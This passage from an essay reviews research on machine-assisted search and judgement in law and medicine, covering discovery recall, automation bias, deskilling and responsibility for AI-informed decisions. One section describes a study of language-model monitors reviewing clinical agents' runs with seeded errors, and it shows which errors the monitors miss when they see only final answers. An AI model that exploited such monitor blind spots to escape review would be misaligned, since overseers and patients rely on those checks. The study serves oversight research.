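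Blair and Maron then took samples from the documents that the searches had not returned and asked the lawyers to judge them, without saying where they came from. The lawyers believed they had found 75% of the relevant documents, but on average they had found about 20%. About 79% of the documents they did have were relevant, so nothing in the results looked wrong.

Many of the missed documents used unexpected words. The lawsuit concerned an accident, and people who wrote about it critically called it an "accident", while people who might have been to blame called it an "unfortunate situation" or a "difficulty". The search therefore tended to miss letters by the people whose letters mattered most.

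Document review has changed a lot since then. *Can Robots Be Lawyers?* (Remus and Levy, 2017) describes how machine learning now classifies documents for discovery, the stage of a US lawsuit in which each side has to hand over relevant documents. Language models can also recognise that a document is about an accident when it doesn't use that word. Lawyers can now estimate recall by sampling the documents the software rejected, rather than relying on their impression of how well the search went.

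Suppose software sorts 100,000 documents and selects 10,000, of which 8,000 prove relevant. Reviewers read a random 1,500 of the 90,000 rejected documents and find 20 relevant ones, or 1.33%. At that rate, about 1,200 of the rejected documents are relevant. Estimated recall is then 8,000 / (8,000 + 1,200), or 87%. Because the sample is small, the true figure could plausibly be from 81% to 92%.

This is a real improvement on what the lawyers did in 1985, but it measures only how many documents are missing. If a single memo among the 90,000 would decide the case, a sample of 1,500 has less than a 2% chance of including it. The reviewers also have to recognise relevant documents, and they will apply whatever theory of the case they have at the time.

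The same difficulty arises when AI checks other AI's work. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Ghafouri (2026) studied programs that look up results and propose orders in a simulated hospital record system. She took 193 correct runs and made 416 copies, each with one deliberate error, such as a dose ten times too high, the wrong patient, or a missing laboratory check. Six language models then reviewed the correct and faulty runs separately.

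She measured how much more often reviewers flagged a faulty run than the correct run it came from, so a reviewer that flags everything scores zero. The table shows the results for errors that left the program's final answer unchanged, when reviewers had instructions to examine each step.

| What the reviewers saw | Faulty runs flagged, minus correct runs flagged | Correct runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
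| Task and final answer | −1 point | 54% |
| Also the program's actions | 46 points | 39% |
| Also the records it received | 81 points | 7% |
| Also its reasoning | 81 points | 6% |

The result in the top row follows from logic. If an error changes nothing the reviewer sees, the reviewer, however capable, has no basis for treating the run with the error differently from the one without it. A doctor who reads only a program's conclusion is in the same position. The other rows show how much reviewers can recover once they have the underlying records.

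The program's reasoning could not replace the records. Reviewers who were also shown it were 18 points worse at noticing when the program had misreported a clinical value, perhaps because a plausible account distracted them from the discrepancy. In a sample of 40 runs that reviewers had passed as safe, nine of their explanations acknowledged that a value contradicted the record.

With full information, reviewers caught 95% of the missing laboratory checks, possibly because the tasks were short and made it fairly clear which check was needed. Omissions are harder to spot when nothing specifies what should be present. Ghafouri cites a 2026 study by Fox and colleagues in which AI reviewers of clinical notes could detect additions and alterations but did little better than chance on omissions.

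A person who knows that something is missing still has to work out whether it matters. *ClinDet-Bench* (Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 16 medical scoring systems. One of them, CHADS2, estimates stroke risk in people with atrial fibrillation, a type of irregular heartbeat. It gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, being 75 or older, and diabetes, and two for an earlier stroke or mini-stroke. A score of 2 or more means high risk.

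If a patient has high blood pressure and diabetes, the score is already 2, and the missing items can't change the conclusion. If a patient of 60 has high blood pressure, no diabetes and no heart failure, the score is 1 without an earlier stroke and 3 with one, so a doctor has to find out whether the patient has had a stroke. In general, let Smin and Smax be the lowest and highest scores that the known facts allow, and T the cut-off. The known facts are enough if Smin ≥ T or Smax < T. This is a small example of the test for separability, which is whether the decision would be the same whatever the missing material contained.

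Watanabe and colleagues tested eight language models on cases that used only scoring systems each model had explained correctly. When every item was present, the models were right in 93% to 100% of cases. When the information was incomplete but sufficient, they were right in 80% to 100%. When it was insufficient, accuracy ranged from 11% for GPT-5.2 to 64% for Llama 4 Maverick, and the models usually gave a definite answer instead of reporting that the score couldn't be determined.

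Asking the models to reason step by step and to abstain when unsure helped, but it also made some of them too cautious. Llama 4 Maverick rose to 86% on the cases with insufficient information but fell from 81% to 62% on those with enough. Of 125 errors that models made when reasoning step by step, 102 came from filling a gap with a plausible value. Developers have since released stronger models, which may do better. The test was easier than most real searches because each scoring system lists exactly what could be missing, whereas the lawyers in 1985 had no such list.

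### Where separation works

Lists of this kind are the best evidence that searching can be separated from judging. Once doctors have agreed on the five items in CHADS2, the score is the same whether a nurse, a doctor or a program collects them. The near-perfect results with complete information suggest that the step that remains after collection is easy. The tool the Los Angeles court is considering for debt claims has the same design, with a separate search for each legal requirement.

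A checklist works because people have already judged which facts are relevant, and they can change their minds. A later version of CHADS2 added vascular disease, sex and a further age band. If software had collected only the original five items, doctors would have had to search again to use the new score.

Finding which law was in force on a given date is another search that someone can define in advance. De Martim (2026), in *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity*, argues that legal search tools often do this badly because they look for passages that resemble the question, and a passage can resemble the question without being valid law. These tools invent fewer sources than a language model working alone, but they can return real sources that are incomplete or out of date.

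He describes three ways a search tool can fail. It may return a clause without the words that govern it. For example, a passage in Brazil's constitution lists "religious entities and temples of any cult", but the reader can't tell its legal effect without knowing that the article forbids the government to tax them. The tool may also return the wrong version of a law, particularly since an amending statute often gives only the new wording, so someone has to work through the amendments to reconstruct the text for an earlier date. Or it may return the right text without showing which official act made it law.

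De Martim proposes storing the structure, dates and official acts explicitly and retrieving them by fixed rules, leaving the language model to interpret the question and write up the answer. He has not tested this against existing tools, but the reasoning is sound for questions that official acts settle. When a new statute contradicts an old one without repealing it, whether the old one is still in force is a matter of interpretation, and he says the system should flag the conflict for a person.

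Evidence from finance shows more directly that finding a fact and using it are different abilities. In *Reading Is Not Using*, Liu and Liu (2026) wrote a paragraph about a specific financial risk, such as a costly legal settlement, for each of 12 US companies and inserted it into a condensed version of the company's annual report. They added unrelated text to produce documents of different lengths, from 2,000 tokens (short pieces of words) to 128,000, about the length of a long book. At each length, they asked a language model whether to buy or sell the shares, and separately asked it about the risk.

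At 2,000 tokens, the paragraph describing the risk raised the model's probability of recommending a sale by 3.2 percentage points. By 32,000 tokens, it had no more effect than an irrelevant paragraph, although even at 128,000 tokens the model could still report the risk correctly for all 12 companies. The same gap between reporting a risk and weighing it in the recommendation appeared with 20 genuine disclosures in complete annual reports. With a larger model, the effect was still 3.4 points at full length, so greater capability postpones the problem but perhaps doesn't remove it.

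Liu and Liu also tried several ways of organising the work. Having the model summarise the document in pieces made things worse, because the summaries dropped the risk before the model reached its decision. Repeating the paragraph word for word near the question did little. Placing a short, structured statement of the relevant facts just before the decision raised the effect to 8.5 points at full length. A statement written by the researchers worked as well as one the model extracted.

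That last result supports the view that searching can be separated from judging, since it made no difference who prepared the material. But whether the researchers or the model prepared it, the risk to restate had already been identified. The general summary failed because the model had no information about what the decision would depend on. The study also doesn't establish how much the risk should have affected the recommendation, so a larger effect isn't necessarily better.

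Hospitals and courts need to test more than a system's recall. A program may find the woman's old scan every time and still make the recommendation it would have made without it. A better check is to remove the scan and see whether the recommendation changes.

### Systems that plan their own searches

Even if searching and judging can't be separated, a machine could do both instead of a person. Such a system, usually called an agent, can search, form a hypothesis and search again, as the doctor did with the tired patient.

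*Enhancing Judgment Document Generation via Agentic Legal Information Collection and Rubric-Guided Optimization* (Su, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Judge-R1, a system for Chinese criminal cases. Given the facts, Judge-R1 writes several queries about different legal aspects, such as the elements of the offence and the factors that affect sentencing. It selects the applicable laws and precedents from the results, then drafts the whole judgment, including the sentence. Its first ten search results contained 92% of the relevant legal material on average, compared with 83% for the best earlier method and 26% for a standard keyword search.

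The drafts improved less evenly. On a scale where 1 means matching the real sentence exactly, the smaller of two versions scored 0.66 for prison terms and 0.49 for fines. A similar model without search scored 0.64 and 0.50. Adding an ordinary search to that model lowered its score for prison terms to 0.58, a further sign that more material doesn't automatically produce better conclusions.

A system like this avoids the loss that comes from passing a summary to someone else, but it selects sources to suit its own theory of the case. This makes the draft hard for a judge to check, because the sources will probably support the conclusion even when a different theory would have led to other sources. Ghafouri's results suggest giving the judge the underlying records and a list of the searches, though the list would include only the searches the system ran. A court could also have a second system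 search for support for the opposite conclusion, which would restore some of the competition between analogies that Levi valued.

Judge-R1 learned what to look for by training on past cases, with rewards for finding the laws and precedents that the dataset listed as correct for each one. This is a reasonable way to learn what courts usually rely on, but it doesn't reward noticing a similarity that no court has yet accepted, as the lawyers in the underwear case had to when they relied on a decision about ginger beer.

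## How professionals judge once the machine has gone first

A judge who checks a finished draft has already read its conclusion, and a radiologist may open a scan that software has marked. Researchers have run experiments with law students, radiologists, family doctors and members of the public to study how seeing the machine's output first affects their decisions. A few have also studied how well people work afterwards without the software.

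### Following a better source

Automation bias means giving a machine's output more weight than its accuracy warrants. The term is often used for any mistake someone makes by following a machine. That is too broad, because a person can sensibly follow a source more accurate than they are and still be wrong sometimes.

Suppose a clerk checks 100 debt claims. Working alone, the clerk would get 80 right. The software gets 90 right, and the two overlap like this:

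| | Clerk alone would be right | Clerk alone would be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Software right | 76 | 14 |
| Software wrong | 4 | 6 |

A clerk who always follows the software gains 14 correct answers and loses 4, ending with 90. If nothing in those four files shows that the software is wrong, following it is reasonable. But if the page the software cites gives a different date from the one in its explanation, and the clerk ticks "Satisfied" anyway, the clerk is giving the software more weight than the evidence supports.

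The most informative cases are therefore those where the machine is wrong and the person would have been right without it. Worledge and colleagues regard accepting the machine's answer in these cases as the most damaging form of automation bias. Overall accuracy can hide this bias. In this example, the clerk's accuracy rises by ten points even though the clerk makes four new mistakes.

### Law students checking debt claims

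In the default judgment experiment, researchers randomly assigned 66 law students to review real Los Angeles debt files with or without the Default Assistant. Each student first had 80 minutes of training, designed with a court attorney who specialises in this work, and then reviewed 12 cases.

The tool saved students about 13 seconds per requirement on average. Accuracy rose by an average of 5.3 percentage points, but the gain varied widely between requirements. The table shows accuracy on each requirement and how many fewer errors students made with the tool.

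| Requirement | Students alone | Tool alone | Students with tool | Fewer errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance owed | 86% | 94% | 95% | 62% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 89% | 92% | 48% |
| Last payment and time limit | 78% | 87% | 88% | 47% |
| Agreement to the debt | 95% | 96% | 98% | 60% |
| Sworn declaration | 97% | 98% | 99% | 57% |
| Chain of ownership | 88% | 92% | 93% | 44% |
| Request matches complaint | 90% | 93% | 91% | 5% |

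Only the first three reductions are statistically significant. Under the last requirement, the lender must not ask the court for more than it claimed in its complaint. Here students with the tool did slightly worse than the tool alone, and barely better than students without it.

The tool changed the kind of errors students made more than the number. Of the 204 reviews in each group, 18 involved a real mismatch. Students without the tool caught 11 of these and objected to 13 sound requests, making 20 errors in total. Students with the tool caught 17 but objected to about 18 sound requests, making 19 errors. If ordering an absent debtor to pay too much is worse than checking a sound request twice, the tool helped more than the accuracy figure suggests. The researchers caution that the change in mismatches caught comes from one or two cases, presumably ones that several students reviewed.

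To measure over-reliance, Worledge and colleagues looked at the cases where the tool's recommendation was wrong and compared how often students with and without the tool got them right. Students with the tool corrected most of its mistakes, but across the requirements they got fewer of these cases right than students without it. The difference was only a few cases for each requirement, and students gained more from following correct recommendations than they lost by following wrong ones.

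This comparison is based on a small number of errors. The accuracy figures imply that the tool was wrong in roughly 100 of some 1,400 recommendations, and only about four of those errors were on the sworn declaration. The answer key is also uncertain, because it came from a majority vote of three research assistants. Before the third vote, pairs of assistants disagreed about the time limit in 12% of cases, close to the tool's own error rate of 13%, so some of the tool's apparent mistakes may have been defensible.

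Court staff may also behave differently from the students. In a random sample of 92 requests for default judgment, the court had rejected none on the grounds studied, although six had serious defects. The students were much more willing to reject claims. People who seldom reject claims and have four minutes per case might accept a wrong "Satisfied" more often. The experiment was also a single four-hour session, too short to show whether students would check less carefully after months of mostly correct recommendations.

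### Wrong suggestions in mammography

Radiologists made far more mistakes in an earlier experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023), which *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews. The researchers showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms and asked them to rate each on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists believed a new AI product had suggested a rating for each one, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves. They made the first ten correct to establish trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

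| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups of radiologists did almost equally well when the AI's suggestions were right, but when the suggestions were wrong, the most experienced were right more than twice as often as the least experienced, though still less than half the time. A hospital that looked only at cases where the AI was right might therefore conclude, mistakenly, that experience no longer mattered.

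These figures compare right suggestions with wrong ones, and the radiologists never rated the mammograms without any suggestion. Part of the fall may therefore come from lacking a correct suggestion, and only the rest from being misled by a wrong one. The suggestions were also wrong far more often than those of software in clinical use, and no patient's care depended on the ratings. The experiment is good evidence that even very experienced radiologists can be misled, but it is not a reliable measure of how often this happens in practice.

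A missing flag can mislead people too. The review describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 mammograms with and without AI. On cancers that the software missed, their median sensitivity was 71% without AI and 39% with it. This is closer to the test in the clerk example, because the same readers had found many of these cancers unaided. But the sample was small, and the researchers deliberately included many cases the software got wrong.

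Some of this may have little to do with machines. In another experiment, the same wrong advice was attributed to either an AI system or a human expert, and it reduced doctors' accuracy by a similar amount whichever source was named. Teaching doctors about AI doesn't reliably prevent the problem. In a trial of 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, those who received deliberately wrong suggestions in three of six cases reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered suggestions. No untrained doctors took part, so the course may still have reduced the harm.

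In the Swedish screening trial, radiologists found more cancers with AI than without it, which is a reason not to generalise from these experiments to screening as a whole. The trial's software was wrong much less often than the software in the experiments, and most of the women had no cancer that could be missed. Radiologists in the trial may still have made some of the same mistakes, but the gains outweighed them.

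### Doctors working with language models

A radiologist can check a mark on a scan by looking at that spot. Checking a language model's diagnosis can take much the same reasoning as making one, which may be why the first large test was disappointing. In 2024 Goh and colleagues gave 50 US doctors difficult written cases and randomly assigned half the doctors to use GPT-4 alongside their usual reference sources. Raters scored the doctors' reasoning without knowing who had used GPT-4. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The true difference could plausibly be anything from 4 points worse to 8 points better with GPT-4.

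GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so the doctors would have scored higher by copying its answers. The more likely problem here is automation neglect, which means giving a machine's output too little weight. Goh and colleagues suggested that doctors may have asked poor questions or dismissed correct answers that contradicted their first impression, but did not test either explanation.

Later trials have been more favourable. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) mentions one that found a modest improvement in patient care tasks, and others suggesting that the benefit depends on training or on how doctors and the model work together.

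In one experiment, 13 Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. In about half of the consultations, chosen at random, software listened to the conversation and displayed possible diagnoses and further questions to ask. Doctors could submit up to three diagnoses. The correct one was among them in 74.6% of consultations with the software and 62.3% without it. Their first choice was correct in 57.0% with the software and 47.8% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Consultations took about 11% longer with the software.

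The doctors working without AI could not look anything up, which probably made the software seem more useful than it would be in an ordinary surgery. At least one author is affiliated with the company that makes the software.

The study's best feature is that the software also generated suggestions during consultations without AI assistance, but did not display them. When its leading suggestion was wrong, doctors who could not see it made the same mistake in 38.8% of cases, compared with 55.8% among doctors who could. Doctors would therefore have made most of these shared mistakes anyway. The difference of 17 percentage points is an estimate of the effect of seeing the suggestion, and it was not statistically significant.

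Who uses the model also matters. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025), Yu, Chen and colleagues gave 28 Chinese doctors five cases each of rare blood diseases. The doctors diagnosed each case, then could revise their diagnosis after seeing ten suggestions from OpenAI's o1 model, and again after seeing the model's reasoning. Less experienced doctors became significantly more accurate, while specialists did not. When the model's suggestions left out the correct diagnosis, doctors often failed to improve and some got worse.

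Developers have since replaced the models used in these trials. The newer models make fewer mistakes, so doctors have fewer chances to be misled but also less practice in noticing when something is wrong.

### Deciding before seeing the answer

One safeguard is to have professionals record their own answer before they see the machine's. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues tested this in *Who Goes First?* (2022) with 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 kinds of abnormality in X-rays of 40 dogs. Eleven saw the AI's predictions along with each image. The other eight gave their own answers before seeing the predictions and could then change them.

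The software flagged any abnormality it scored at 60% or higher. Radiologists who saw the flags from the start agreed with 71% of them, compared with 65% for those who answered first. The effect was clearest near the cut-off. Radiologists who saw the flags from the start reported 20% of the abnormalities scored just below 60% and 48% of those scored just above it. For those who answered first, the figures were 25% and 40%. The images on either side of the cut-off were probably similar, so most of the jump seems to come from the flag.

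Radiologists who answered first were about as accurate as the other group (90% against 91%). On abnormalities that experts usually agree about, they were right more often when the AI was wrong (66% against 62%) but less often when it was right (94% against 96%). With so few participants, these differences could all be due to chance. The AI alone was right 94% of the time, so relying on it less was bound to lead to some mistakes.

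The radiologists who answered first revised only 70 of 10,560 answers, including about 5% of those where they disagreed with the AI. They may have become attached to their own first answer instead of the machine's. Yu and colleagues also had doctors answer first, but the less experienced ones benefited from the suggestions that followed. A list of rare diseases can remind a doctor of one they had not considered, whereas a flag on an X-ray often marks something the radiologist has already looked at and dismissed.

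Fogliato and colleagues expected the extra step to slow radiologists down, but it didn't. The median time per image was 139 seconds for those who answered first and 152 for the others. For abnormalities that needed urgent treatment, the order barely changed how often radiologists agreed with a flag. A clinic that adopted this safeguard might therefore see little benefit in urgent cases, though it would have a record of what its radiologists thought before the AI influenced them.

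### Explanations and citations

Explanations should help people notice a machine's mistakes, but they can also make a wrong answer more convincing. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 published cases from a short description and a scan. One group had no AI help. The others saw a single diagnosis from GPT-4, a list of five possible diagnoses with brief reasons, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

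Compared with no help, a single diagnosis improved radiologists' accuracy by 5.0 percentage points, a list of diagnoses by 2.5 and step-by-step reasoning by 12.2. Only the last improvement was statistically significant. When the diagnosis at the top of the list was wrong, radiologists followed it in 63% to 80% of cases, depending on whether the reasons given for it were correct. With step-by-step reasoning, they followed a wrong diagnosis in about 30% of cases.

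The list did worst, which is surprising because doctors are taught to consider several diagnoses to avoid settling on one too early. But GPT-4's accuracy also varied with the format. It was right in 16 of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step and in 15 when it gave a single diagnosis. When it gave a list, its top diagnosis was right in 13. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format, the advantage of step-by-step reasoning was no longer significant. That comparison doesn't settle the question, because it leaves out some of the cases where the format could matter most. The formats also produced different wrong answers, some of which may have been more tempting than others. Part of the 12-point improvement probably came from better diagnoses, and it is unclear how much came from the explanations.

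Worledge and colleagues chose citations for the Default Assistant because earlier studies had found that free-form explanations increased reliance on wrong recommendations, while explanations that let people check the evidence could reduce it. Their own experiment can't confirm this because no group received recommendations without citations.

The closest legal comparison they cite is a 2024 experiment by Nielsen and colleagues with 206 law students. Highlighting relevant passages in legal complaints cut the students' time by 30% with no measured loss of quality, whereas AI summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality. These results are a good reason to point people to the original text. Highlighting and citations save time because checking a passage is quicker than finding it, but a person who reads only the cited passages will still miss whatever the search left out.

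### Showing the machine's answer only in some cases

Another approach is to let the AI decide some cases alone and leave the rest to people, as the chest X-ray experiment suggested. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) tested several such arrangements on members of the public checking facts. In the first stage, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each. They could search the web, earned more for accurate answers, and saw GPT-4o's probability that each statement was true. The researchers had adjusted these probabilities so that, for instance, about 80% of the statements rated 80% were true.

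This makes it easy to work out how often people would be right if they simply followed the AI. If the AI gives a probability x that a statement is true, the best guess is "true" when x is above 50% and "false" when it is below. That guess is right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. The researchers then estimated V(x), the share of statements that people judged correctly after seeing x. People should decide the case if V(x) is higher than the probability that the guess is right, and the AI should decide it if V(x) is lower.

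The AI alone was right more often than people when it gave a probability below 33% or above 69%. When it gave a probability of 81%, following it would have been right 81% of the time, while people were right about 79% of the time. At 24%, following it would have been right 76% of the time, and people were right 73% of the time. At 57%, people did better, with 64% right compared with 57% for following the AI.

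People also worked less hard when the AI was confident, spending about 40% less time on a statement the AI rated as certainly true than on one it gave a 50% probability. Saving effort on easy cases is sensible, but these people did less research and then relied too heavily on what they had found instead of following the AI. Of the statements they rated as certainly false, 29% were true. In the researchers' model, people's mistakes came mainly from overconfidence in their own evidence, whereas in the corresponding model for radiologists, giving the AI too little weight accounted for more of the error.

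From these results, the researchers predicted how accurate different arrangements would be:

| Arrangement | Predicted accuracy |
|---|---|
| People decide everything without AI | 67.3% |
| People decide everything and see the AI's probability | 73.5% |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest without AI | 74.8% |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest and see its probability | 75.1% |

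They then tested these arrangements on new participants, and the results were within 1.6 percentage points of the predictions. GPT-4o would have been right 73.3% of the time if it had decided every case. Dividing the cases therefore helped a little, but once the AI was handling the cases it was confident about, showing people its probability for the rest added almost nothing.

The benefit of dividing cases between people and AI shrinks as the AI improves. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, the best division would send far fewer statements to people and would be only negligibly more accurate than the AI alone. Their estimate is for people with no special training checking factual statements with known answers. A doctor who can examine the patient has more to contribute than these checkers did.

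None of these measures removes the problem. Having people answer first affected their agreement with the AI more than their accuracy, and dividing the cases added only one or two points over always showing people the AI's answer. The improvement from step-by-step reasoning looks larger, but some of it came from the AI's greater accuracy. The effects of any of these measures could also differ over several years as people's skills change.

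### Skill after working with AI

The best-known evidence that people lose skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. Software can draw a box around a suspicious area on the screen. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced such software. They looked only at colonoscopies done without it. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies in the three months before the software was introduced, and in 22.4% of 648 in the three months after.

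The fall was unlikely to be chance, but the study was observational and many other things could have changed between the two periods. For example, the doctors may have seen patients with fewer adenomas, although the detection rate was still lower after the researchers adjusted for some differences. *Augmentation or erosion?* treats the result as an early signal and says the cause could be a change in behaviour or organisation. *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy* also urges caution, but accepts that the software may change how doctors work. A doctor used to the boxes might look less carefully without them, a change of habit that is perhaps easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

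A Norwegian trial found no such fall. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. They measured how often the doctors found a polyp (a growth on the bowel wall) at least 5 millimetres across.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
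|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps while using the software. Afterwards, their rate was only slightly higher than at the start, after allowing for which doctor did each colonoscopy. The unadjusted difference was larger because doctors who already had high rates did most of the later colonoscopies. So the doctors appear to have neither lost skill nor learned anything lasting from the software.

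The Norwegian trial is better designed than the Polish study, because the researchers planned it in advance and followed the same doctors after the software was removed, but it doesn't refute the Polish result. Every doctor went through the three periods in the same order, and three of the seven less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last period. The measure also excluded polyps smaller than 5 millimetres, and in an earlier randomised trial much of the benefit of such software came from finding small adenomas. If doctors became worse only at spotting the smallest polyps, the Norwegian trial would not have detected the decline. In Poland, the software was still in routine use during the second period, so doctors switched between working with and without it.

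Some loss of unaided skill may be acceptable if the software is always available and reliable. But the eye-tracking study shows why the loss could still matter. When software misses a cancer, the patient depends on a reader who can find it without a prompt.

### Learning to judge without searching

Experienced doctors learned to search before the software arrived, but trainees may never have to. In *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, Toma and Yusupov (2026) argue that automating routine cases will leave doctors with only the hardest ones while their expertise deteriorates. They do not test this claim, but it is plausible because a doctor who has seen hundreds of ordinary scans is more likely to recognise an odd one.

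The little evidence on trainees suggests the opposite. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared three Polish doctors who had learned colonoscopy with AI to three who had learned without it. Each then did 1,000 colonoscopies unaided. Those trained with AI found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, against 30.3% for the others. The AI-trained doctors also found more sessile lesions, which are flatter and easier to overlook (12.5% against 7.1%), and seem to have spent about a minute longer looking, although the time was missing from 38% of records.

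The five-point difference could easily reflect which doctors happened to be in each group. Although there were 6,000 patients, the comparison is between three doctors and three others, and individual doctors vary a lot. Among the seven less experienced Norwegians, detection rates ranged from 22% to 46% before they used any AI.

The trainees in Poland were also still searching for themselves, steering the camera and examining the bowel wall while the software highlighted things they might have missed, much as an instructor would. Legal software can do far more of the searching. The Default Assistant picks out a few pages for each requirement, so a junior lawyer who relied on it might never read the rest of the file. Even if AI helps people learn colonoscopy, that is weak evidence that it helps them learn to review documents.

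The experiments with law students don't fill this gap, because they measured work done with the tools and not what students could do later without them. Speed and confidence are poor evidence of learning. In *JudgmentLens*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 16 people without legal training a tool that explains Chinese court judgments and links each explanation to the original passage. The participants finished their tasks faster than with an ordinary PDF and felt they understood the decisions better, but their comprehension scores were not reliably higher. A trainee could likewise feel that they were learning from a tool when they were only working faster.

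Some judgement can be taught without much searching, because people can evidently learn from selected examples how to assess the material in front of them. Law schools have long used edited judgments, and medical students study scans that a teacher has chosen. In the default judgment experiment, 80 minutes of training with real examples was enough for students without the tool to reject 8 of 11 claims that had serious defects.

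Material that someone else has selected is less useful for teaching trainees what to look for, because that person has already decided what is relevant. Searching also shows trainees what an ordinary file contains, which helps them notice when something is missing. They could search some of their case files in full themselves before seeing the software's results. This would take longer with a 55-page file than it did with an X-ray of a dog, and the extra time would add up in a court with 30,000 requests a year. But a clerk who has only seen the date of last payment as an extracted quotation has had no chance to learn that some of the entries lenders record as payments are refunds.

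## Being responsible for a decision a machine worked out

Suppose a clerk who has never learned to look for refunds accepts the software's answer, "Satisfied". The judge signs the order, and the man pays $4,200 on a claim the lender filed three months too late. Asking who is responsible could mean four different things.

### Four kinds of responsibility

Causal responsibility means having helped to bring about the outcome, as the lender, the developer, the clerk, the judge and the software all did.

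Role responsibility comes with a position. A judge who signs an order has to answer for it, even if the judge was careful. That means explaining the order and putting it right if possible.

Blame is different, because a person has to deserve it. In 1962 the English philosopher P. F. Strawson connected blame with reactions such as resentment, which make sense towards a careless clerk but not towards a program. A clerk who ignored a warning on the screen would deserve some blame, but one whose copy of the file lacked the page about the refund would not.

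Someone may also owe compensation. An employer who did nothing wrong often has to pay for an employee's mistake, and an insurer pays because it sold a policy. The lender might have to return the $4,200 even if it honestly thought a refund counted as a payment.

Much of the philosophical argument about AI concerns blame. An injured patient may care more about getting an explanation and compensation, and can get both even when nobody deserves blame.

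### When deference deserves blame

Philosophers usually say that a person deserves blame for an outcome only if they controlled their actions and knew, or should have known, the facts that made those actions wrong.

A doctor who adopts the software's recommendation normally has control over the decision, since they could have ordered a different test. They have less control if the hospital disciplines staff who override the software or gives them too little time to do anything except accept its answer.

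The knowledge condition is harder to apply. A doctor who defers hasn't worked out the answer, so doesn't know that the recommendation is wrong. But ignorance is a poor excuse when the facts were easy to find. If the Default Assistant gives the wrong date next to a link to the right page, the clerk could have caught the mistake by opening the page. A doctor who sees only "8% risk of cancer" has no similar way to find out that the program misread the edge of a shadow.

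Professionals deserve blame for deferring to a source if they had the time, skill and material for a check that would have revealed the error. They also deserve blame if they had no good reason to trust the source, for example because nobody had tested the program on patients like theirs. Otherwise, deferring to a more accurate source can be responsible, even if it sometimes leads to a mistake.

### The responsibility gap

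In 2004 Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, argued that learning machines would cause harm for which it would be unfair to hold anyone responsible. His argument has six steps:

1. It is fair to hold people responsible only if they knew the relevant facts and had enough control over what happened.
2. The operator of an ordinary machine has that control, because the manual describes what the machine will do. If the machine does something else, the manufacturer is responsible.
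3. A learning machine acts on rules that it has acquired from examples or experience. Nobody wrote these rules, and in a neural network nobody can read them.
4. Neither the manufacturer nor the operator can therefore predict what the machine will do in every case.
5. For some of the harm it causes, nobody had enough control to be responsible.
6. Society won't give these machines up, so it will have to live with the gap.

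One of Matthias's examples is a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower and then leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor. Another, close to the lung case, is a program that looks for cancer cells in needle biopsies. Its designers have made missed cancers very unlikely by accepting more false alarms. He asks who is responsible when the program diagnoses cancer in a healthy person.

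A pathologist could check every result and take responsibility for it. Matthias rejects this solution because the program was meant for places without an experienced pathologist, and nobody would need it where one was available. Breast screening in Sweden has since shown that software can help even where experts are available, because it saved radiologists a lot of reading. But a weaker version of his point still holds, because the more thoroughly an expert checks each result, the less time the software saves.

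The usual reply to the argument is that people control the decision to rely on the machine, even if they can't control each output. A hospital that knows a program misses one cancer in five can't predict which patients with cancer will get a false all-clear, but it can predict roughly how many will and compare that with how many its own doctors miss. The designers of the biopsy program also chose to accept more false alarms, and they can explain that choice to a patient who had one. Matthias partly accepts this reply, since he says a manufacturer may be responsible for selling a lift without proper warnings.

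This reply is strong when somebody measured the error rate and had a real alternative, but weaker when the machine fails in a way no reasonable test would have revealed. It also applies to whoever made the choice, who may not be the junior doctor whose hospital bought the software.

Another reply is that several people can share responsibility. The developer answers for the training data and testing, the hospital for choosing the program and giving staff time to check it, and the doctor for noticing what was visible. Sharing responsibility does not necessarily reduce each person's blame, despite the old worry that people in large organisations will each blame the others. If the developer hid a known fault and the doctor ignored an obvious sign of it, both may deserve as much blame as either would alone.

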